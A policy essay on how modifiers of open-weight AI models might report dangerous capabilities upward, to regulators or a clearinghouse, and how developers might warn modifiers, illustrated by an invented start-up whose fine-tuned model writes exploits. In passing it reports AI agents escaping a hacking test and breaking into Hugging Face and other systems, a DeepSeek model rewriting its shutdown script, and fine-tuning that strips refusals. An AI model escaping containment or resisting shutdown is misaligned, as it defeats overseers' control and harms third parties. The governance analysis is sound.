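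A report about a fine-tuned open-weight model doesn't fit these programmes well, because the start-up has not bypassed anyone's safeguards and its base model may come from a company with no programme. Developers have also set up two arrangements among themselves, but neither includes a modifier with a dozen staff. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an older statement, describes a pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about significant risks. Several large developers now also share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

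Developers may also prefer not to know what modifiers have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. Leaving a report unanswered creates less of a record than investigating it. For these reports to be useful, a law would therefore have to require modifiers to send them and developers to accept, acknowledge and assess them.

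### Upward reporting in chemicals and software

Two EU laws already require companies to send safety information back to their suppliers. One is REACH, the main EU regulation on chemicals, which dates from 2006. Its Article 34, as set out in the UK's copy, *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020), applies to everyone in a chemical's supply chain. They must pass new information about the chemical's hazardous properties to the next company up the chain, whatever the chemical is used for. They must also pass on information that casts doubt on the precautions in the supplier's safety data sheet, but only for uses the sheet covers. Distributors must relay what they receive.

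REACH also lets customers give suppliers information before a problem arises. *Information in the Supply Chain*, from Ireland's chemicals regulator, the HSA, explains that a customer may tell its supplier how it uses a substance so that the supplier's registration can cover that use. The start-up could similarly ask the developer, before fine-tuning, whether its safety tests had accounted for training the model to find flaws.

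Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open-source. It must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and share any fix it has developed. These duties, in Article 13(6), do not yet apply. According to Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report attacks and serious incidents to authorities has applied since September 11, 2026.

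The European Commission has since narrowed the duty through guidance, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company does not have to report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component has no maintainer, or if the company no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. If the maintainer has its own reporting channel, the company should use it.

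The Act would not cover the start-up's discovery even after 2027, because the ability to write exploits endangers other people's software but isn't a vulnerability in the base model. If customers use the start-up's service only through a web browser, it would generally fall outside the Act as well.

### What carries over to a capability

Vulnerability reporting works because the maintainer can issue a patch and most users want to install it. The original developer of a model could publish a safer version, but nobody can remove a capability from weights that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants an attack tool would keep using those.

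This changes how long a report must stay secret. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually keeps quiet until users have had time to install the patch. The start-up's method would remain dangerous for as long as copies of the base model were useful to attackers, so there is no obvious date to publish the details. The duty to share a fix is also much weaker. The start-up could tell the developer which training examples had taught the model to write exploits, so that honest modifiers could leave them out, but malicious modifiers would look for those examples to use them.

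The Commission's exception for problems that the maintainer already knows about would work well for AI models, because it would spare developers thousands of reports that somebody had removed a model's refusals. The exception for companies that no longer rely on the maintainer would not work well, because it could release most modifiers of open-weight models from the duty. Someone who downloads a model and trains a private version often no longer needs its developer.

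REACH is the better precedent here. A supplier can't patch a hazardous chemical either, so it revises its safety information and the precautions it recommends. REACH also requires customers to report hazards regardless of their own intentions. Under a similar rule, a start-up that meant to use its model only for defence would still have to report that the model could be used for attacks. And if distributors had to relay reports, a hub such as Hugging Face could forward them to a developer the modifier had never dealt with.

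The comparison with chemicals is limited because the hazard that a customer reports under REACH belongs to the substance it bought, whereas the start-up's model became dangerous only after the start-up changed it. A law for AI would have to require modifiers to report what the base model becomes after a particular kind of training.

A duty to report to the original developer would need its own protection for those who report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, but that protection doesn't cover reports to a component's maker. A start-up that tells a large AI company about an attack tool the start-up itself built may also worry more about a lawsuit than a software company would when reporting someone else's bug.

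### Reports to a competitor

The original developer may compete with the modifier. AI companies sell coding and security tools, and the developer would learn from the start-up's report that a small set of flaws and repairs greatly improves this model. It could use that to build a rival product, and an audit right would give it even more information.

The start-up can partly protect itself by reporting the subject and size of its training data but not the data itself. This makes the developer's findings somewhat less accurate. If its staff try the same kind of training with different examples and see no gain, they won't know whether the start-up was wrong or had better data. The law could forbid the developer from using a report for anything except safety work, though a modifier would struggle to prove that a rival product came from its report.

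An intermediary would help more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer. It could also receive capability reports, check the start-up's data confidentially and give the developer only the result. They point to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to take part.

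### Original developers abroad

Many modifiers build on models from another country. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheaper, worked well and were easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

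Lawmakers who share that view are unlikely to require American companies to tell Chinese developers how to turn their models into better attack tools. Information that helps a developer make its next model safer could also help the developer or its government build a more dangerous one. A ban on some uses wouldn't remove the problem soon. The chairs warned that replacing the models later would take years.

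The modifier still has some reason to warn the foreign developer, because the developer decides what to release next and a dangerous successor would be available to attackers everywhere. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer will sometimes act on a known hacking risk. A brief warning that training on security flaws had made the model able to write exploits might be enough to prompt a test, and it would not have to reveal the data or the method.

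The EU has only limited power over these developers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral as signatories, but not Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta, an American developer of open-weight models, is not listed either. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they haven't made even the Code's modest promise to tell modifiers about reporting channels. A law could let modifiers of these companies' models report to an authority in their own country, which would decide how much to pass on to the developer.

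## Reports to a regulator

A modifier may prefer to report to a public authority if the original developer is a competitor, is based abroad or never replies. But as of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States would require the start-up to tell anyone in government that its model writes exploits. These laws mostly cover companies that train very large models, and most of the reports they require are about harm that has already happened.

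### What a modifier must file in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a modifier's filing duties depend on whether it counts as a provider and whether the modified model belongs to the systemic-risk class. A modifier normally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

| Modifier's position | Notice to the Commission | Documents | Incident reports |
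|---|---|---|---|
| Below the compute line | None | None | None |
| Above the line, ordinary general-purpose model | None | Yes, about the modification | None |
| Above the line, systemic-risk model | Within two weeks | Yes, about the modification | Without undue delay |

The two-week limit in Article 52 starts when the model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or when the provider learns that it will. A company planning a very large training run can often work this out in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

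To meet the condition, a model's general abilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If a modified mid-sized model became excellent at writing exploits but stayed ordinary at everything else, the modifier would probably have no duty to notify.

The Act's preamble limits the modifier's documentation to the change itself. The modifier can add a description of what it did, including any new training data, to the original developer's documents. It has to show these to the AI Office only on request, so a dangerous result could be documented without any official seeing it.

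Only providers of systemic-risk models have to report incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, covers "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible measures to correct them. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

The start-up is in the first row of the table, so it files no reports. Article 73 separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but a tool that checks code would not normally be high-risk.

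The AI Office might still hear about the start-up's model indirectly. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can send the Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November meeting of the Act's advisory forum at which the Office presented its own review of capabilities and incidents, so the Office follows capabilities as well as harm. But the start-up has no duty to tell the Office or the panel anything.

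### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report even this one.

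The doubt comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on consequences. In the summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system must directly or indirectly cause one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

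The attack on Hugging Face arguably did none of these. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but as Fischer and Presta note, the guidelines aren't binding.

OpenAI's practice has varied. It filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found it hard to fit that event into the definition of a serious incident. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

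If OpenAI's test environment had contained its models in July, they would have been just as capable of breaking into another company, but there would have been no break-in and so no incident to report. The start-up's exploits have likewise worked only in its own tests, so the Act's incident duty would not cover them even if it applied to the start-up.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends widening the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. According to the brief, the public learned of the recent break-ins through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. According to Hennis, near misses are already among the grounds on which signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must reassess their safety framework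 or update their report on a model, though the Act itself never mentions them.

A near-miss rule would have covered an escape that someone stopped just before the models reached Hugging Face. It would probably not cover what happened at the start-up, because nothing nearly went wrong. An engineer asked for an exploit, the model supplied it, and the engineer ran it safely. The law would have to name the capability itself to make that result reportable.

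### California, New York and Illinois

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since passed its own law, SB 53, followed by New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

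| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Can it cover a modifier? | Only one that counts as the developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Does fine-tuning compute count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is reportable? | Critical safety incidents | Same | Same |
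| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If life is in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The compute rule does not settle what happens when one company does the original training and another does the fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows the same rule in California.

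Suppose a modifier uses 10^22 FLOP to change a base model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the original compute counts towards the modifier's total, this very small job makes it a frontier developer, the laws' term for the companies they regulate. If only its own compute counts, it falls short of the threshold by a factor of 10,000. New York's definition favours the second reading, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves those words out, so a prosecutor there would have slightly more room to argue for the first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models as outside New York's law, but doesn't list companies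 that fine-tune them.

The start-up is not covered under either reading, because its base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its own training added almost nothing. But the ambiguity will matter more as base models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

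A modifier that did fall under these laws would still rarely have anything to report. New York and Illinois list four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's definition is essentially the same:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
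3. developers lose control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the fourth can arise before anyone is hurt, and it concerns a model's conduct. A model that writes exploits for anyone who asks does not meet it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. OpenAI responded to its models' attack by asking the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

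New York's legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that incident reports would help the government monitor models if dangerous advanced capabilities emerged, but the definition of an incident they adopted will seldom lead to such reports.

In New York and Illinois, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A large company that found a dangerous new skill before release might have to mention it in that summary, but a modifier with a dozen staff has no such duty.

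The start-up could try the public channel, since both states will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. But the form has to include the reasons the event qualifies as one, and the start-up has none to give. The authorities may also choose not to review reports from the public.

### Federal rules and bills

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI break-ins, let alone new capabilities. The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no compute threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Someone who modifies a model could be covered if the director set the threshold low enough, but they would not have to take part.

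The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not bind the start-up, because it binds only the handful of large companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Those companies committed to layers of internal controls and audits.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could affect modifiers mainly by displacing state law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, the companies that put models to use. A modifier is partly a developer and partly a deployer, so how much a state could still require of it would depend on whether courts treated it as one or the other.

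An earlier federal rule did cover dangerous capabilities found before they caused harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the government the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

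### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind *Deep Ignorance*) proposes a system for reporting dangerous capabilities instead of incidents, adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. A finder with evidence of a dangerous capability tells a coordinator inside the US government, who passes the important reports to defenders who can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

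They take their definition of a dual-use capability from the 2023 executive order. The definition covers a model that performs so well at a task that it seriously threatens security or public health. One example in the order is powerful hacking by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, which describes the start-up's model fairly well.

Finders would include AI developers and independent researchers, and some reports would be compulsory. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues would start with the most advanced models, but they expect the system may later need more kinds of finder, because people can bring out new capabilities in weaker models with scaffolding and other improvements after training. In one of their two worked examples, somebody improves an open-source tool for biological design, the new version gives real help in designing pathogens, and the reports let governments follow progress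 in the field and prepare countermeasures.

The coordinator then has to decide which reports matter. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues want developers and agencies to agree on a common scheme for this, modelled on one that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. CISA's staff answer set questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, and the answers determine how urgently to respond. An invented version for capabilities might treat the start-up's report like this:

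| Question | The start-up's answer | Effect on urgency |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gain? | 40 working exploits out of 100, against 2 before | Raises it |
| Who can use the model? | Twelve employees | Lowers it |
| Can an outsider repeat the change cheaply? | Yes, with a public base model and about 100 million tokens | Raises it |
| Can any freely available model already do as well? | Unknown | Needs a test |

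The start-up's copy is only a small part of the danger, because anyone can download the same base model. The third answer could therefore make the report urgent even if the start-up deleted its copy that afternoon, while the fourth answer could make the report routine.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues propose that the President or Congress put a lead agency in charge of each working group of defenders. Government can fix weaknesses in public systems and weigh the effect on other countries. AI companies can limit the immediate risk and work on longer-term countermeasures. Cloud companies can tighten security, keep records and help enforce the rules. The start-up trained its model on rented servers, so its cloud company could check that nobody else had access to them.

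O'Brien, Ee and colleagues' plan needs a clearer definition than the one they borrowed. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company may report everything because it fears punishment for silence, or nothing because it is unsure of its legal protection. As a warning about over-reporting, they cite the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States and has struggled to manage them.

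A coordinator would at least tell modifiers where to send a report. Fischer and Presta recount that when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. If OpenAI wrote to a general inbox, a small modifier is unlikely to find the right official by itself.

### Who should see which facts

Sending every report to everyone would spread trade secrets and dangerous knowledge. Kolt and colleagues therefore sort the information by recipient. Facts about how a company trains and uses its models would go only to government. Facts about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts.

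Part of the start-up's report fits this division well. Government would learn the size, sources and content of the training data. Other developers would learn that training on flaws and repairs can teach a model to write exploits. This would tell them what to test for without giving a rival enough information to copy the start-up's product.

The division is harder to maintain elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and don't draw a precise line between them. They also put evidence of dangerous capabilities in the group that more people see. That makes sense if the evidence is a test score, but a working exploit for widely used software is also evidence, and far fewer people should have it.

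Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues intend this rule to stop companies from benefiting without taking part. They suggest that all developers of frontier models could join, but don't discuss small modifiers. If modifiers could also join, then in return for its report, the start-up would get early notice of what others had found. But an attacker could set up a company and file one plausible report to get the same notices, so someone would have to vet the members.

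Kolt and colleagues set four conditions for government agencies that receive reports. An agency must be able to protect sensitive information, have the technical expertise to understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. No single agency has to meet all four conditions for every subject, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients in their own fields.

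### Registration with a burden of proof

The proposals from O'Brien, Ee and colleagues and from Kolt and colleagues are mainly about sharing information. Williams and colleagues sketch, as a fallback, a duty that would also restrain the modifier. If the three-question test covered a modification, the modifier would have to register with the regulator and then show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

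The start-up could try to meet this duty by showing that freely available models already write exploits as well as its own does. It could also train the model to refuse requests for exploits and keep the weights on its own servers, or sell only finished lists of flaws so that customers never use the model directly. Selling only lists would be the easiest option to verify, because the regulator would not have to trust the model's refusals.

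Requiring a start-up to justify itself before it can go ahead gives the regulator more control than a notice does. It is also harder for the company, which may know too little about the underlying model to answer. The regulator could help by obtaining the original developer's test results, which the developer might never give to a small customer. If the developer is foreign, the regulator might not get them either.

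Reviewing demonstrations would also take much longer than reading notices. In the earlier invented example, a subject filter followed by a test left about 280 reports to review. At ten working days each, reviewing them would occupy about 13 full-time specialists for a year. A well-funded regulator could manage that, but not the roughly 10,000 reports that arrived without the filter, which would need about 460 specialists.

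### What governments and companies have adopted

None of these proposals has become law as a whole, but the state laws contain parts of them. These laws set up official channels for reports, protect the reports' confidentiality and allow the authorities to pass them on to other agencies. This resembles the coordinator's job, except that the reports are about incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists choices that California still faces, including which companies to cover and how to triage information about incidents.

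Reporting on capabilities is most developed in private arrangements between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which several large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm. How they use the agreement in practice is unclear. It is deliberately narrow and does not include a regulator in the exchange.

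The register-and-demonstrate duty has the weakest counterpart. In the EU, a modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risk, but nearly all modifiers fall below the compute threshold.

### The start-up's report from filing to action

If a coordinator existed and the law required capability reports, the start-up's case might run as follows.

| Time | Event |
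|---|---|
| Day 1 | The start-up sends a short notice naming the base model, the kind of training, the three exploits and the people with access |
| Day 2 | The coordinator asks the start-up to keep the weights private and postpone its launch, and alerts CISA and CAISI |
| Week 1 | The start-up tests both models and sends the scores |
| Week 2 | CAISI repeats the test on the start-up's servers and compares the result with other freely available models |
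| Week 3 | The coordinator warns the original developer and other developers, without passing on the training data |
| Weeks 4 to 8 | CISA's staff use the model to look for exploitable flaws in important software and tell the people who maintain it |
| Week 9 | The start-up launches a service that lists flaws but gives customers no access to the model |

The work in weeks 4 to 8 probably does the most good, because maintainers can repair the software that a modified version would attack, no matter who has a copy of the base model. Similarly, in one of O'Brien, Ee and colleagues' examples, government and developers find a hacking capability before release and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

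The timetable depends on the start-up being in the United States and willing to help. The start-up could refuse the coordinator's request on day 2, because a clearinghouse passes on information and can't forbid a launch. Under the duty that Williams and colleagues sketch, the regulator could insist on proof before a launch. If another group fine-tunes the same base model in week 2, it may have working exploits long before hospitals and power companies have installed the fixes.

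If the test in week 2 showed that several public models already write exploits equally well, the coordinator could close the case and the start-up could launch a month earlier. A regulator that wants honest reports from small companies needs to find this out quickly, because a start-up that loses two months of sales over a harmless finding will be slower to report the next one.

### Confidentiality and the danger of a central store

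The start-up would be telling the government that it had built an attack tool, and would want to know who else could read the report. New York and the Illinois bill both exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information law. Both also allow only authorised staff to see summaries about internal use. But both let the authorities forward incident reports to other parts of government, including the state legislature in Illinois, and each transfer creates another copy to protect.

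Both states will also publish anonymised summaries, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Anonymising works when there are many reports. But if only one company has reported that training a model on flaws and repairs makes it able to write exploits, a summary without the company's name could still identify it to competitors and give attackers the idea.

Reports kept from the public can still be stolen. A full collection would show which base models are easiest to turn into weapons and what kind of training that takes. An attacker who stole all of it could choose the best method instead of being limited to the one in a single report. The Medicare breach showed that AI agents can already get into government systems, although a store of these reports should be much better guarded than the statistics portal breached there.

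The coordinator could reduce the danger by holding less information. If the reports were split between specialist agencies, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, a thief who broke into the cybersecurity agency would find nothing about pathogens. But with a complete split, no one would notice if the same base model had produced dangerous results in both fields.

A central index could hold only the base model's name, the field, the size of the gain and a contact for each report, so the start-up's entry would be one line. CISA would keep the test results, and the training examples and exploits would stay on the start-up's servers, where CAISI's staff could examine them without taking a copy. This would rely more on the start-up's own security, which a dozen people may not be able to provide, so the agency might have to pay for better protection or move the most dangerous files to a machine with no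 network connection.

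## Warnings from original developers to modifiers

The start-up might never have built an attack tool if the original developer had warned it that training this model on flaws and their repairs also teaches it to exploit the flaws. The start-up could have chosen different data, or tested after the first few hours of training whether the model could exploit flaws. A duty to give such warnings would fall on far fewer organisations than a duty to report. But a developer can warn only of risks it knows about, and attackers can also read a public warning.

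### What a useful warning contains

An invented warning for the start-up's base model might read:

> Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of security flaws and their fixes raised this model's score on an exploit-writing test from 2 to 38 out of 100. Fine-tuning usually removes the model's refusals of hacking requests, even when the data is harmless. After any training on security material, modifiers should repeat the exploit test on a copy that does not refuse. The safety assessment for this release covers versions that score up to 20.

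The start-up would see that its plan closely matched the change that caused the trouble. It would also know not to rely on the model's refusals, and which specific test to run. The developer's safety argument stops at a score of 20, and nobody has assessed whether the model is safe to release above that. A general warning that "fine-tuning may affect safety" would not have changed what the start-up did, because it is true of almost every model.

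Modifiers also need to know which safeguards a download doesn't include. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The filters run on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the model should plan for the higher figure.

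### Risks known at release and risks found later

A developer can list known risks on the download page, where modifiers will see them before they start, and can delay the release if a risk looks serious. A warning about a risk found after release has to reach modifiers who may have finished their projects months ago and have no reason to revisit the page. It also has to include more than the earlier warning, because modifiers need to know which versions of the original model are affected and whether to retest the models they have already built.

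If the start-up reported its exploits, the developer could send other modifiers a short notice within days, naming the kind of training involved, and add figures once its staff had repeated the experiment. Waiting for the figures would leave those modifiers unwarned for weeks. A hasty notice may be wrong, but in that case a modifier who acts on it only runs an unnecessary test.

REACH, the EU chemicals law that makes customers report hazards to their suppliers, also requires a supplier that learns of a new hazard to revise its safety data sheet without delay and send the new version to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months. Chemical suppliers can do this because they know who their customers are. The developer of a hosted model also knows its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't.

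### Article 53(1)(b) and the documentation form

The nearest thing to a warning duty in the EU AI Act is Article 53(1)(b). The provider of a general-purpose model must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

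- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- information about the training data

None of these items covers what happens when somebody modifies the model. One could argue that the general requirement goes further than the list. If a developer knows that a weekend of training turns its model into an attack tool, a customer who hasn't been told this hardly has a good understanding of the model's capabilities. But the developer could reply that the Act requires it to describe the model it supplied, not versions that others might make. The article also protects trade secrets, which gives the developer another reason to disclose little.

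The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for this duty. The form covers much the same facts as the annex and marks which of them go to downstream companies and which go only to the authorities. It has a field for the original model's name if the model is a modified version of another, but no field for modifications that raised risk in testing. So neither the Act nor the form expressly requires a developer to name dangerous modifications.

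Signatories to the Code promise to answer, normally within 14 days, when a company requests further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The start-up could therefore ask what fine-tuning on security flaws does to the model. However, it would already have to suspect the problem, and the developer would have to have investigated it.

Article 53(1)(b) has two further gaps. It benefits companies that build AI systems, so it may not help a researcher who fine-tunes a model and publishes only the weights. It is also subject to the Act's open-source exemption. The start-up's base model is too large to qualify, so its developer would normally have to provide the documentation, but the developer of a smaller open-source model could provide none.

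### Safe operating limits

Williams and colleagues propose going well beyond this documentation. Developers would test which modifications could raise risk and then state "safe parameters", limits within which a modifier can work without making the model unacceptably dangerous. The limits depend on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would build a buffer into this argument to allow for likely changes and tell modifiers at what point they have probably used it up.

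Suppose the developer of the start-up's base model had tried several amounts of training and got these invented results:

| Training on flaws and repairs | Working exploits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10 million tokens | 5 |
| 30 million tokens | 14 |
| 100 million tokens | 38 |

If the safety case is valid for scores up to 20, the developer could set the limit at 30 million tokens. A modifier who stayed below that limit could rely on the developer's safety case, which Williams and colleagues suggest as one way for modifiers to meet their safety duties. The start-up used about 100 million tokens, so it would have known before it began that it needed its own test.

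Such a limit is only approximate. Better examples might produce the same gain from a tenth of the data, and a modifier who also adds scaffolding might pass 20 exploits without any more training. Since nobody can yet calculate the effect of fine-tuning in advance, the limit covers only the kinds of change the developer tried. It also has to count all tokens added since the original release. Otherwise three successive modifiers could each add 29 million tokens, for a total of 87 million, without any of them exceeding the limit.

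Williams and colleagues also recommend clear version numbers, which would help with this. Someone who builds on a modified model needs to know which release it started from and what others have changed since. If the developer later discovers that one release is unusually easy to turn into an attack tool, it can use version records to identify whose models need retesting.

Developers would also list prohibited changes in their licences. Williams and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. Taken literally, this prohibition would forbid much ordinary work, because training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. A ban on deliberately removing safeguards, or on training with exploits, would be easier to obey. Williams and colleagues worry that developers under pressure might prohibit all modification, which would deprive society of the many useful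 versions. A stated limit seems better than a total ban for the start-up, whose project was legitimate and only needed an extra test.

Another proposal is for original developers to supply or recommend tests for modified models. This would help small companies most, since they can run a test more easily than they can choose or build one.

Finally, developers would notify a modifier, wherever possible, if its change appears to have raised risk. A company that hosts fine-tuning could do this routinely. Williams and colleagues accept that many duties on original developers would be impractical for open-weight models, but developers could still partly fulfil this one. Z.ai, for example, could test the three fine-tuned versions listed on GLM-5.3's download page and write to their publishers.

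### Directions for use on food additives

EU food law has a more demanding version of this duty. Under Regulation 1333/2008 on food additives, a company that sells an additive to food manufacturers must include instructions if the buyer couldn't use it properly without them. The label must also carry a batch number and, where the law limits how much of a substance food may contain, either state the maximum quantity or give the buyer enough information to comply.

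Sodium nitrite preserves cured meat but is poisonous in larger amounts. Regulators set the safe dose and the supplier passes it on, so a sausage maker doesn't have to work it out. A comparable rule for AI would require the developer to state how much of a given kind of training is safe, and the model's version would take the place of the supplier's batch number.

It is hard to determine how much security training a model can safely receive. Before the EU permits a food additive, scientists assess how much of it people can safely eat, and the same amount has much the same effect from one product to the next. No authority has approved the start-up's base model for any amount of security training, and the effect varies with the training examples and method. A legislature could still require developers to publish the results of the modifications they have tested, but it could not sensibly require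 them to give a single safe amount for all modifications.

The EU also does not rely on labels alone for nitrite. Suppliers may sell it for food use only when mixed with salt or a salt substitute, so a cook who added too much would make the sausage too salty to eat before the nitrite reached a deadly dose. Filtering hazardous texts out of a model's training data is a similar precaution, though a modifier can undo it much more easily.

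The additives law also requires a producer or user of an additive to immediately tell the European Commission of new information that might affect the safety assessment. The Commission can then change the rules for every buyer, including those the producer doesn't know.

### What open-weight developers publish

Published practice in 2025 and 2026 mostly falls short of the invented warning. OpenAI came closest in August 2025, when it warned in the gpt-oss model card that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or cause harm, that OpenAI could not withdraw access, and that companies might need to add their own safeguards. Wallace and colleagues published the results of OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning the same day, so modifiers could see which kinds of training the company had tried in biology and hacking, and how much each had helped. They offered the method as guidance for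 other developers' releases, but did not give modifiers a safe operating limit.

In its April 2025 card for Llama 4, Meta advises developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own application before they deploy it. Meta also permits fine-tuning for languages beyond the 12 it supports, and makes the modifier responsible for doing so safely. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't identify any change that Meta found to be risky. In its card for Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, the French company Mistral recommends fine-tuning the model to create subject-matter experts. The card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no warning that some subjects are more dangerous than others.

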